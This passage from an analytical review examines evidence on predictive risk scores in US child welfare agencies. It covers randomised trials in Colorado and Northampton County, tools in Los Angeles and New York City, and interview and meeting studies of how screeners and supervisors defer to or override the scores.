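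Within 75 days, 0.36 percent of children entered foster care when the team had used the score, compared with 0.13 percent when it had not (about 16 of 4,424 children and 10 of 7,819). Haim and Vaithianathan describe this as a small but significant rise. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for the kinds of cases in which teams chose to look up the score, and after two years the difference (2.1 percent against 1.7 percent) was no longer significant. The result is a reason to run a better study of removals, but it doesn't show that using the score caused any.

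Haim and Vaithianathan favour following the score more than Grimon and Mills do. They found that the score predicted removals within two years better than the teams' screening decisions did, and suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring referrals by default unless the team gives reasons not to. But developers built the model to predict removal, while the teams had to decide whether the current allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. A team that correctly closes a trivial report about a troubled family counts as wrong in this comparison if that family later loses a child for another reason. The hospital records from Larimer County are a fairer test, and they gave little support to a default rule.

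The effects in the western county were concentrated in the first months and then faded, even though teams looked up the score more often over time. Workers might have learned to disregard it. They might also have learned from it and applied that knowledge in afternoon meetings, which would shrink the difference between the two sets of meetings. In Larimer County, the reduction in harm was similar through the first three quarters of the trial, and the follow-up was too short to judge the last quarter. Neither pattern suggests that workers became steadily more dependent on the score, although each study covers less than two years of use.

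## Scores given to supervisors and the Northampton County trial

The Colorado trials were too small, or lost too much of their control group, to show whether scores lead to more removals. A trial in Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania, did find more removals. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by the economists Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, describes the trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, had access to a risk score alongside the usual case records for a randomly chosen share of the referrals.

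Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for those at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. They conclude that algorithms can improve targeting while people still make the decisions.

The trial is the most direct evidence so far that scores increase removals, because chance determined which referrals came with a score. But it doesn't show that the extra removals were mistakes.

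The result may rest on a small number of children. County officials have put the chance of placement for "very high" risk children at 38 percent. Suppose a tenth of the trial's referrals were in that category and half of those came with a score. Each group would then have about 240 high-risk children, and about 90 of the children without scores would enter care. Chance could easily produce a gap of several percentage points between groups that small. A gap would have to reach about 9 points, or some 20 children, to be statistically significant, so the trial could reliably detect only a large effect.

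### What supervisors in Northampton saw

The county contracted the Centre for Social Data Analytics in March 2021 to build a tool that would use hundreds of pieces of child welfare data, according to the centre's *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021). The centre also built the tools in Larimer and Douglas counties. Baron referred to "our model" when speaking to StateScoop about the trial, which leaves it unclear how separate the evaluators were from its builders.

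LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* describes an early demonstration to the county council. The score appeared on a speedometer-style dial numbered 1 to 20 and divided into five colours. Light blue meant very low risk, roughly a 1 percent chance of placement within a year, and bright red meant very high risk.

At that point the county used the score only to check decisions not to investigate. A screener read the report without seeing a score. If the screener wanted to close it, a supervisor ran the file through the tool, and if the score was between 1 and 8 the supervisor did not have to read the file. That rule built deference to the tool into the procedure, but in favour of leaving families alone. If a screener overlooked a danger to a child with no history, a low score would allow the supervisor, who was the person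 most likely to notice the mistake, to skip the file.

The trial concerned investigations, where a supervisor has more influence over what happens to the child. Baron told StateScoop that the score was "nudging the supervisor and the workers to pay particular attention to that family" and was not an instruction to remove a child. Baron said a high score meant only that the model predicted a very high likelihood of the child's removal two years later.

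That prediction is awkward to give to a supervisor of an investigation because the supervisor, unlike a hotline screener, can help make it come true by having the child placed. A supervisor who reads that a child will probably enter foster care within two years might reasonably look harder at the family, or decide that the agency may as well act now. If either response led to a placement, the prediction would later be counted as correct.

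### Deference or better detection

Suppose an investigator finds nothing urgent in a home, but a score of 20 leads the supervisor to order a second visit. If that visit uncovers an untreated injury and the agency removes the child, the score helped the agency find a danger it had missed. The supervisor would be deferring to the score by seeking removal even though the second visit turned up nothing.

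In a more ambiguous and perhaps common case, the second visit reveals an empty fridge and a missed dental appointment. Investigators would find the same things in many low-scoring families if they visited twice. The extra scrutiny then produces more evidence even though the child is in no more danger than other children, and a supervisor already worried by the score might give that evidence too much weight.

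The results fit all of these accounts. If supervisors fear blame for ignoring a high score more than for ignoring a low one, placements should rise among high-scoring children and change little among the rest. The same should happen if supervisors use the score well and closer scrutiny uncovers serious danger mainly in high-risk families. Eiermann's study of 121 counties, most of which used scores during investigations, found a similar rise in confirmed maltreatment among high-risk children, but no fall in later confirmations for the same children. In Northampton, later referrals did fall, which is some evidence of better detection there.

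Several kinds of data could separate the two readings more cleanly.

| Evidence | If supervisors detected more danger | If supervisors deferred to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's opinion, recorded before and after seeing the score | Changes mostly after someone checks the file or the family again | Changes without any new information |
| Grounds for removal in the case file | As serious as in removals made without a score | Weaker |
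| Court decisions | Judges uphold the extra removals about as often as others | Judges send more of these children home early |
| Children just inside and just outside the red band | Similar placement rates | More placements just inside it |
| Hospital records for every child, at home or in care | Fewer injuries | Little change, or more harm |

None of these tests is perfect. A judge may defer to the agency, for example, so a high rate of upheld removals would not prove that the removals were needed. Hospital records are the most useful because, as in the Larimer trial, they don't depend on the agency's own decisions.

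### Why later referrals could fall anyway

Later referrals may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom neighbours and teachers might report. Baron, however, described the fall to StateScoop as evidence that children were safer.

Take 100 high-risk children. Suppose 40 percent of those who stay at home are the subject of another report within a year, compared with 5 percent of those in care. If the agency places 40 children, the expected number with a new report is

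60 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.05 = 26.

If the score leads the agency to place 50 instead, the number is

50 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.05 = 22.5.

New reports have fallen by 13 percent, but the children who stayed at home are no safer. The referral figures would be the same whether the ten extra children removed had been in danger or safe at home.

Counting referrals only among children who stayed at home doesn't solve the problem. If supervisors remove more of the children at greatest risk, those left at home will be at lower risk on average, and their referral rate will fall even if nobody helps them.

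In this example, ten extra placements can explain a drop of 3.5 children with new reports. A much larger drop would suggest that something else had improved, perhaps because services helped families whose children stayed at home. Services also bring families into contact with more professionals, many of whom must report suspected abuse, so a fall in referrals despite that contact would be more encouraging.

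### Does placement help children in borderline cases?

Even a perfect record of the supervisors' reasoning would not show whether the extra placements were good for the children. Children who enter foster care usually do worse later than other children, but they also had worse lives beforehand. Economists have tried to separate the effect of foster care from the effect of those earlier lives by using the way agencies assign cases. In many offices a new case goes to the next investigator on a rota, and some investigators remove children more readily than others, so similar children have different chances of removal depending on which investigator they happen to get.

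Suppose strict investigators remove 5 percent of the children they see and lenient ones remove 3 percent. Placement then depends on which investigator is assigned for 2 in 100 children. If police later arrest 10.2 percent of the children seen by strict investigators and 10.0 percent of those seen by lenient ones, the 0.2-point gap comes from those 2 in 100, and placement raised their chance of arrest by 0.2 / 2, or 10 percentage points. The calculation assumes that strict investigators differ from lenient ones only in how often they remove children. If they also arrange more therapy, the estimated effect of foster care will include the therapy's effects.

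Joseph Doyle's 2007 study of Illinois found that school-age children in such borderline cases tended to do better when they stayed at home. Placement seemed to lead to more delinquency and teenage births and to lower earnings, though the estimates were imprecise. Baron, one of the researchers in the Northampton trial, and Max Gross found the opposite in a 2022 study of Michigan. Placement there reduced later maltreatment and improved school attendance and mathematics scores. The gains appeared after children had left foster care, when most were back with their parents, so Gross and Baron suggest that the parents had changed in the meantime.

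Anthony Bald and colleagues found that removal in Rhode Island improved the test scores of young girls but had no clear benefit for boys or older children. Ronja Helénsdotter's research on Sweden suggests that removal increased the risk that a young person would die, largely through suicide.

These results need not contradict each other. Foster care in Illinois often lasted for years, whereas most of the Michigan children went home after a year or two. The studies also differ in the children's ages, the homes they went to and the help their parents received. The same placement decision could therefore help a young child in one system and harm a teenager in another.

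Kroeger, Monahan and Perry, in *How Can Research Improve Foster Care Policy and Practice*, call the findings mixed and "arguably only relevant for a small subset of the foster care population". The same caution applies to the Northampton trial, because the studies concern children about whom investigators disagree, while the trial's extra placements were children with the highest predicted risk. Those children might benefit more from placement than the usual borderline case if the score revealed serious danger, but less if supervisors simply deferred to it.

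Defector's *New York’s Use of AI for Family Policing*, a critical essay from 2026, cites a study of 3.4 million foster care records that found no relationship between removals and child mortality. This is evidence against the idea that removing more children reliably saves lives. But totals can't show what happened to particular children, and deaths are too rare to reflect most of the harm or benefit of foster care.

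Whether the increase in placements in Northampton is worrying therefore depends partly on how placement affects children there. The increase could be welcome if placements work as they did in Michigan, but it should be seen as a harm caused by the tool if they follow the Illinois pattern. The trial's placement figures can't show which is the case without later data on the children's health, schooling and time in care.

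### Closer supervision in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County has given scores to supervisors of open investigations since August 2021. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, explain that the model uses 292 facts from child welfare records to predict foster placement within two years. In testing, 57 percent of the children in the top tenth later entered care, compared with 8 percent of the other children investigated. (The developers say that the model classified 83 percent of test cases correctly, but their figure of 0.83 measures how well it ranks children, like the Colorado model's 76 in 100.)

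An investigation gets an "Enhanced Support" label if its score is in the top tenth and at least one child is 10 or younger. The label means that the investigation should be supervised more closely, not that a child should be removed. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that deaths and near-deaths after labelled investigations were 23 percent lower in the pilot offices than after equally high-risk investigations elsewhere in the county. Staff in the pilot offices also made more contacts and consulted more people who knew the family.

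If those figures are right, supervisors used the score mainly as a reason to check. But the county did not choose the three pilot offices at random, so their staff or local services may have been improving anyway. The people reporting the result also developed the model.

Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* says that the pilot offices had "no race-based increases in out-of-home placements". A leaflet by the advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures makes the broader claim that foster care placements did not increase. The county's wording would still be accurate if placements had risen equally for every racial group.

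In July 2025 three offices began using the model to look for investigations they could end early. A referral qualifies if its score is in the lower half and it meets several other conditions, including having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff then review the file, often contact the person who made the report, and decide together whether to continue. Between mid-July and mid-December the tool flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations.

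Staff in all three offices told the developers that the tool sometimes flagged neglect referrals that plainly needed an investigation. Most of these families had little recorded history, so the model gave them low scores. Staff noticed the problem because they read the hotline worker's account before agreeing to a review meeting. The interviews can't show how many mistakes staff missed, but the procedure requires staff to read that account, a step Northampton's early rule let supervisors skip.

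An earlier Los Angeles review also found reasons to disagree with low scores. Staff examined 40 referrals involving Black children whom the model rated low-risk but the hotline had sent for investigation. None of the investigations had substantiated an allegation or led to a case. Staff still concluded that the hotline had acted appropriately, because many families needed follow-up, often for domestic violence.

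### New York City's hidden ranking

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a model to choose investigations for extra review, but hides the scores from reviewers and investigators. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model runs on about the tenth day of an investigation and estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next two years. The highest estimate in a family sets its rank. A quality assurance unit reviews about 3,000 of the 50,000 investigations each year, starting with the highest-ranked families.

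Withholding the score prevents a reviewer from treating a family who scored 19 differently from one who scored 17. The model can still influence reviewers who know how the unit chooses cases, because they know that every family on the list ranked high.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that, as part of the review, a senior specialist may meet the investigators and direct them to take steps they would otherwise have skipped, such as more interviews, referrals to services, and consultations with the agency's family court lawyers. The city's official entry says that the tool doesn't support decisions about services or interventions beyond selecting cases for review. That is true of the model's direct use, but that selection can still lead to an intervention.

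In an internal audit obtained by The Markup, ACS acknowledged that predictions about the flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare even among families at high risk. A flag can still be a good reason to read a file carefully, but not to remove a child. ACS also compared the model's choices with those of experienced caseworkers and, as Vice reported, judged that the model identified risk better and produced fewer false positives. That comparison covered the selection of families for review and did not examine what reviewers then do.

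Nobody has measured whether the reviews affect removals. A spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that ACS had not studied the effect on case outcomes and that designing such an experiment wasn't feasible. However, the agency could estimate the effect from the way it already selects families for review. If the unit has room for 250 reviews in a month, the family ranked 250th gets one and the family ranked 251st doesn't, although their predicted risks are almost identical. Comparing many such families would show whether a review makes removal more likely, at least near the cutoff. Investigators don't know the scores, so the scores couldn't bias the comparison by influencing their decisions.

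Defector notes that New York has removed significantly fewer children in recent years. The tool evidently did not prevent that decline, but the city was also spending more on preventive services and changing its policies. Removals among flagged families could have risen while the total fell.

For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) conducted 39 interviews with 12 Black parents affected by the city's risk modelling. The parents said they felt its effects through compulsory services and the way caseworkers treated them. However, The Markup found that ACS doesn't tell families when the algorithm flags them, so parents have little way to distinguish the effects of a flag from those of an ordinary investigation.

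ACS updated the model in 2025. The previous version used about 142,000 observations from 2014 to 2016 for training, according to the earlier edition of NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025). The new version uses about 815,000 observations from 2012 to 2022 and also ranks families in the agency's CARES track. Many of the newer records come from years when the reviews were already happening. If closer review led investigators to substantiate more abuse, the new training data may partly reflect the model's own influence.

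In February 2025 the agency also began scoring children whose families had been receiving preventive services for about 100 days. Senior staff use the ranking to decide which families should have an ACS specialist at their next planning meeting. The specialist might arrange better help, but is also another official who could conclude that the help isn't working.

### Why the stage may matter

The Northampton result looks at odds with the hotline studies, but the tools differ in several ways that could affect removals.

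| Place | Who receives the score or flag | When | What a high score leads to | Evidence on removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Screener and supervisor | Before a visit | Investigation by default | No clear overall rise |
| Larimer County | Screening team | Before a visit | No set action | Too imprecise to tell |
| Northampton County | Supervisor | During an investigation | Closer attention, with no set action | More among children at highest risk |
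| Los Angeles County | Supervisor | During an investigation | Closer supervision | County reports no race-based increase |
| New York City | Reviewer, who does not see the score | About day 10 | Quality review | ACS has not studied it |

The simplest explanation is that a score shown to a supervisor is fewer steps away from a removal than a hotline score is. A hotline score affects removals only by influencing which families are investigated. During an investigation, removal is already possible, and the supervisor helps decide whether to pursue it.

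The supervisor's position may also encourage deference to the score. An investigator who has met the parents has information the model lacks, but a supervisor with many cases often relies on the file and the investigator's account. The score may be one of the few pieces of information the supervisor receives independently of the investigator. That makes it useful for spotting a case the investigator has misjudged, but also a tempting substitute for a visit the supervisor can't make. In Larimer, a supervisor impressed by a high score still had to persuade the rest of the team.

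New York's review unit can take only a fixed number of families, so choosing one means passing over another. A Northampton supervisor who pays more attention to a high-scoring family may not face as visible a trade-off.

The apparent conflict may be partly statistical. Grimon and Mills couldn't rule out that scores increased removals in Larimer by nearly half, because so few children there entered care. Northampton's high-risk children were much more likely to enter care, which makes a change easier to detect. So the two trials could have found different results even if scores had the same proportional effect on removals in both counties.

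## What workers say about scores in meetings and interviews

The trials compare hundreds of decisions at a time, so they can't show what a worker was thinking when a high score appeared beside a minor allegation. Two groups of researchers studied workers' reasoning more directly. One transcribed screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, and the other observed and interviewed screeners in Allegheny County. Workers in both places often disagreed with the score, but some in Allegheny said they had followed high scores they thought were wrong, because managers kept track of how often they disagreed.

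### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

Douglas County videotaped 52 team meetings soon after it introduced its tool. Eiermann and colleagues obtained usable recordings of 41, covering 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on an initial discussion. Only some teams had access to a score, and the county told them to look it up after that discussion.

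A team's reaction to a score depended on whether it fitted what the team had already decided. If it did, someone might say it "sounds about right", and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's view. This resembles the confirmation bias that Selten and colleagues found among Dutch police officers.

Agreement between the score and a team's own judgment was probably weaker evidence than the teams thought. The model calculates the score largely from the family's past contact with child protection, which the team had just read about. A long history could both raise the score and make the team more likely to investigate. If the team had given that history too much weight, the score would have made the team more confident in its mistake.

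Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless. One team, undecided about a complicated referral, looked up the score, got an 8, and felt that it only reflected their own uncertainty. A caseworker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of foster placement, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have chosen a percentage above which it would investigate, but the transcripts show no sign that any did. These workers in effect disregarded middle scores, which McLaughlin and Spiess had suggested withholding.

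Teams discussed scores most when they clashed with the team's own view. Workers often guessed the score in advance. One guessed 8, learned that it was 15, asked about the family's history and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." Others argued that the model gave too much weight to old records or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked information they had. Teams closed two referrals with scores of 19. In one, the agency had already investigated the old concerns about drug use. In the other, a caseworker pointed out that the child had soap to wash with, showed no sign of malnourishment and had eventually got home from school.

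Some of these arguments were sound, because the model doesn't use the current allegation. Others rested on a misunderstanding. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only thing on record was a drink-driving charge, but the model doesn't use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the material. A team can misunderstand a score and still reach a good decision. But workers who can always find a reason to dismiss a score will also dismiss it when it is right, a pattern called algorithm aversion.

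Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate referrals with higher scores, and found no significant association (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98. With so few referrals, the estimate is imprecise. For a family scoring ten points higher than another, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 percent lower odds of an investigation to about 80 percent higher. This rules out teams simply following the score, but the score may still have had a moderate influence.

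### Two decisions that changed

The transcripts are more informative than the regression because they record what a team thought before it saw the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision.

One referral alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details, and the team had decided to close it. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's cuts again. They might have come from scratching, but nobody had ruled out abuse. The team sent the referral to investigation instead.

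The other referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had decided to close it because the child already had another open referral. When the team then saw that the score was 20, a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable," and argued that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

The decision about the cuts is closer to deference to the score. The score contained no information about the injury, and nobody discovered anything new after seeing it. But an unexplained injury is a reasonable ground for a visit whatever the score, so the score of 16 may have led workers to correct a hasty decision. In the sexual abuse referral, the score led to less additional intervention than it might seem, because colleagues were already responsible for looking into the child's situation.

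Both changes were toward investigation, and Eiermann and colleagues report no case in which a team dropped an investigation because of a low score. This fits the small rise in investigations of high-risk referrals in the Douglas trial. But if changes were equally likely in either direction, both would be toward investigation a quarter of the time.

It is also hard to say how rare such changes are. If half of the 207 referrals came with a score, two changes would be about 2 percent of those. But a score can change a decision only when it conflicts with the team's judgment, so the rate among conflicting scores must have been higher.

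In one discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a referral "because of the score". This is the only example Eiermann and colleagues give of a team fearing the consequences of going against the score. They don't list it as a reversal, so the team apparently kept its decision.

Recordings can miss some kinds of deference. A transcript won't show that a caseworker silently dropped an argument after seeing a score of 18. Workers who expect a high score may also favor investigation before anyone looks it up. The staff knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more eager to follow the county's procedure and explain their reasoning aloud.

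The meetings also took place in one county when the tool was new, before workers had much chance to come to rely on it. The county has since updated the tool, and the teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic.

### Guessing at the model in Allegheny

Allegheny's screeners had been using their tool for almost five years when researchers visited in July 2021. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes two visits in which researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

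Most of these workers knew little about how the model worked. The county had deliberately limited what it told them because it worried that they might adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. The workers tried to figure out the model themselves. Screeners bet on what a score would be, and colleagues talked over surprising results across their desks. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

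Workers were partly right about what affects the score. They correctly believed that repeated reports raise it. They also believed that adding people to a referral raises it, but this is true only of adults and alleged victims, and the number of children in itself lowers it. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to an existing case and saw the score go up. The AFST has included the broad type of allegation since 2018, unlike the two Colorado models. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run when nothing seemed to have changed. Experiences like this made some workers distrust the tool, and one screener compared using it to religious faith.

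Workers who knew something about the model could also avoid openly disagreeing with it. One participant mentioned not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that would raise the score unfairly. A worker who holds back on allegations gets a lower score and then agrees with it, so the county's records would show agreement with the tool even though the worker had overruled it.

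### Reasons for overriding a score

Screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they decided whether to override a score mainly by considering what the caller had reported and the circumstances around it. They closed one referral because the score seemed high only on account of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Cheng and colleagues observed a screener who wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a visit to the family would achieve nothing. Workers also distrusted high scores when callers had reported a teenager only for missing school, or when separated parents kept reporting each other. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) dismissed a prison term served ten years earlier as irrelevant.

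Workers also rejected low scores. A caller accused one mother of withholding her daughter's mental health medicine, and the low-risk protocol recommended closing the referral. The screener planned to override that recommendation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before. Another screener recommended investigating a family with a score of 11, which the screener considered low, because the referral combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and urgent dental problems. The screener would have closed the referral if it had included only one or two of these.

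The interviews also help explain why screeners' decisions showed a smaller racial gap than the scores. Five caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that they considered how racial bias might have affected the report or the records. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations may be partly hindsight, because the decisions dated from 2016 to 2018 and the researchers showed workers figures on the racial gap before asking for their views.

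Part of the disagreement was about what a screener should predict. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) describes the model as estimating the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal within two years. Screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the fridge or a caregiver was on drugs. One told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement itself increases the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". A screener who thinks the score predicts the wrong thing has a reason to ignore it, and if they follow it anyway, too much trust in the computer is unlikely to be the cause.

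All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure about a case, and one screener also followed it more when in a hurry. A supervisor described an "iffy" referral that a high score had settled. One screener found the score helpful as a check on personal bias, for instance when a dirty house might offend the screener's taste without being dangerous. Using a score to break a tie can be automation bias if the score is a poor guide in that case, though it isn't deference, because the score doesn't contradict the worker's own assessment.

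### Managers who count overrides

Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. They didn't know of any official limit on overrides, but felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One described referrals with high scores but no safety concerns, and said workers didn't want to be "accused of not using the tool".

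Staff also had to write an explanation each time they overrode the tool. Its designers intended this to encourage reflection, but workers found it tedious. Some had used the explanations to criticise a score and received replies about why the score was right. Some gave up sending feedback, and workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

This is the best evidence for the pressure that critics describe. It also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, in which disagreeing with the score carries a flat penalty even when the disagreement turns out to be right. The pressure was one-sided, because the meetings were about overrides of high scores. Some of it was official policy. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the county's guidelines strongly encouraged staff to investigate the highest-scoring referrals.

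Investigators complained to one supervisor about high-risk referrals that the supervisor had sent on only because of pressure from management. The supervisor couldn't easily explain those decisions, because investigators don't see the score. Kawakami and colleagues watched the same supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 to avoid burdening investigators. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50 percent more investigators if staff always followed the tool.

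Workers also felt pressure to follow scores on referrals that the high-risk protocol didn't cover. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers saw the same screener switch from closing a referral to investigating it after a high score appeared. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low to trigger the protocol. Cheng and colleagues quote another worker who wrongly believed that staff had to investigate every referral in the high-risk band, which began at 15 in the tool's first version.

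That switch suggests that workers may underestimate how much the score affects them. Several said they made their own decisions regardless of the score, yet the county's records show that decisions moved toward the scores after the tool was introduced. But one switch among only seven observed screener recommendations can't show how common the behaviour is.

### A mandatory tool in Wisconsin

Workers in Wisconsin described a stronger form of pressure, at a later stage of the process. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha did two years of fieldwork at a private agency that works with families under contract to the state, where they observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. One of the agency's main tools is Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Workers complete a 104-item assessment of a child, and an algorithm uses the answers to recommend a level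 of foster care from 1 to 5 and to calculate what the state pays the foster parents. Unlike the AFST, CANS is not a predictive risk model.

Sixteen of the 20 people interviewed said they had to use the placement that CANS recommended. In their experience, children were more likely to do well with relatives than in the more restrictive settings the tool recommended. CANS also did not account for the shortage of foster homes.

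The workers couldn't always give the tool good information, either. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), an earlier study of the same child welfare system, 16 of 20 interviewees said that heavy caseloads and other constraints kept them from using algorithms as intended. A proper CANS assessment requires interviews with relatives, teachers and foster parents, but caseworkers had time to interview only the foster parents because the rules required a new assessment every six months.

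This is strong evidence that a mandate can make staff choose a more restrictive option than they think best. But the children were already in foster care, so staff were deciding where they should live, not whether to remove them. Saxena and Guha did not have access to the state's hotline, where screeners use a separate risk tool.

### Who reports choosing the harsher option

Critics claim that workers choose the harsher option to avoid contradicting the tool. The table lists the evidence for this from all three places.

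| What workers said or did | Who | How often | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed high scores against their own judgement because managers tracked overrides | Some Allegheny screeners and supervisors | "Sometimes", with no count | Whether to investigate |
| Switched to investigation, believing that a high score required it | One Allegheny screener | Seen once | Whether to investigate |
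| Feared that a supervisor would overturn a closure because of the score | One Douglas County team | Once | Whether to investigate |
| Reversed a closure after seeing a high score, with no stated fear of contradicting it | Douglas County teams | Twice | Whether to investigate |
| Had to use the recommended foster care placement | 16 of 20 Wisconsin interviewees | As a rule | Where a child already in care should live |

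Nobody in these studies reported removing a child, or recommending removal, to avoid contradicting a score. The studies therefore support the claim only if "the harsher option" means an investigation or a more restrictive foster home. But the researchers mostly talked to people who don't make removal decisions with a score in front of them. Supervisors in Northampton County do see scores when removal is possible, so interviews with them would be a better test.

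It is also unclear how many Allegheny workers felt the pressure. Kawakami and colleagues left out the identifying codes for some sensitive quotations to protect participants, so readers can't tell whether the remarks about managers came from one supervisor or several. County records show that staff regularly overrode the high-risk protocol despite the pressure.

Investigations that workers order against their own judgement could lead to removals. If investigation caused the whole 7-percentage-point gap in removal rates in Allegheny between neglect referrals that were investigated and those that were closed, 100 such investigations would lead to about seven extra removals. The true number is probably lower, because the screener saw no immediate danger in these families.

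Douglas County's teams had less reason to worry about contradicting the score than Allegheny's supervisors did. The teams decided as a group, reached a view before looking at the score, and had no default to override. Allegheny's supervisors had to justify each override of a high score and knew that analysts would count it. If these rules create the pressure to agree with the score, Allegheny could reduce it without changing the model, for example by reviewing decisions that agree with high scores as closely as those that don't. Warning staff not to trust the score too much would probably achieve less, because workers can feel this pressure even when they distrust the score.

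## Whether workers lose professional judgement

The Allegheny screeners who followed scores they thought were wrong still had opinions. A longer-term worry is that staff who see a score on every referral will eventually stop forming them. This could happen in several ways, and different evidence would be needed to show each one.

Workers may lose a skill they stop using. A screener who could once spot a worrying pattern in a family's records might do it badly after five years of looking at the score first. To show this, researchers would have to test the same screeners on cases without scores, before the tool was introduced and again years later, and compare them with a similar group that had never used a tool.

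New staff may never develop professional judgement, because they have never had to make a decision without a risk score. Researchers could test this by comparing recruits who trained with scores and recruits who trained without them, after the same time in the job.

Workers may also keep their skill but stop acting on it because rules or managers discourage them from disagreeing with the score. Researchers could detect this by recording each worker's assessment before the score appears. Changing the rules would solve this problem but would do little for workers who had lost the skill or never had it.

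The field trials can't show whether workers' skills fade or fail to develop, partly because the trials were short but mainly because of their design. In Larimer County, the same teams discussed some families with scores and others without. If using scores had made the workers less skilled, they would have done worse with both groups of families, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the decline. A better trial would give the tool to some offices and not others for several years, then hide the scores from everyone and compare the decisions made in the two sets of offices.

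### Checklists that workers fill in themselves

Much of the evidence on everyday use comes from an older kind of tool, Structured Decision Making, a set of checklists from the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin. A worker answers fixed questions about a family, and the answers add up to a risk level. More than 30 American states have used the checklists.

The strongest statement of the skill-loss argument comes from Queensland, Australia. *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (Gillingham and Humphreys, 2009) is an observational study of how child protection staff used four of these checklists when taking and investigating reports. Staff did not use the tools as the designers intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. Gillingham uses the subtitle of a later paper from his research, *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise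 in child protection practitioners* (2011), to ask whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

However, Gillingham also found that Queensland's workers did not use the family risk checklist to make decisions and saw it as "just another form to fill in". A form that workers ignore when making decisions seems unlikely to weaken their judgement. The two findings could both be true if experienced staff ignored the forms while recruits learned the job from them, or if filling in forms took time away from discussing cases. Observing one department cannot show how skilled its workers would have become without the forms.

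For *All Unhappy Families*, Bosk (2015) interviewed 35 child protection workers in one US state and found a similar split between experienced and newer workers. In that state, the risk level determined how the agency classified a confirmed case and whether the parent's name went on a register of people who had maltreated children. Workers could raise the level but not lower it.

Some of these workers decided first and filled in the checklist afterwards. If the result didn't match their decision, they changed their answers. "Well then I've got to go back and fix it," one said. They could do this because the questions were open to interpretation. For example, a parent doing well in drug treatment could count as having a current drug problem or not. One worker said the result almost always matched his view, while another said they differed 60 percent of the time.

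Workers who adjust a risk score to fit their own judgement are not deferring to the tool, although the agency's records would show that they agreed with it. The practice does not always favour families. Bosk cites a study from 2000 in which Illinois workers inflated risk scores to get services for their clients.

The other 24 workers felt that the checklist restricted their decisions. One said of the classification, "The computer makes it for us." Eleven of them resented this, and 13 welcomed it because it protected them from bias and from responsibility for mistakes. Workers who adjusted their answers were more likely to be white men or to have over eight years' experience. Those who felt restricted were more often women from ethnic minorities or people with two years' experience or less.

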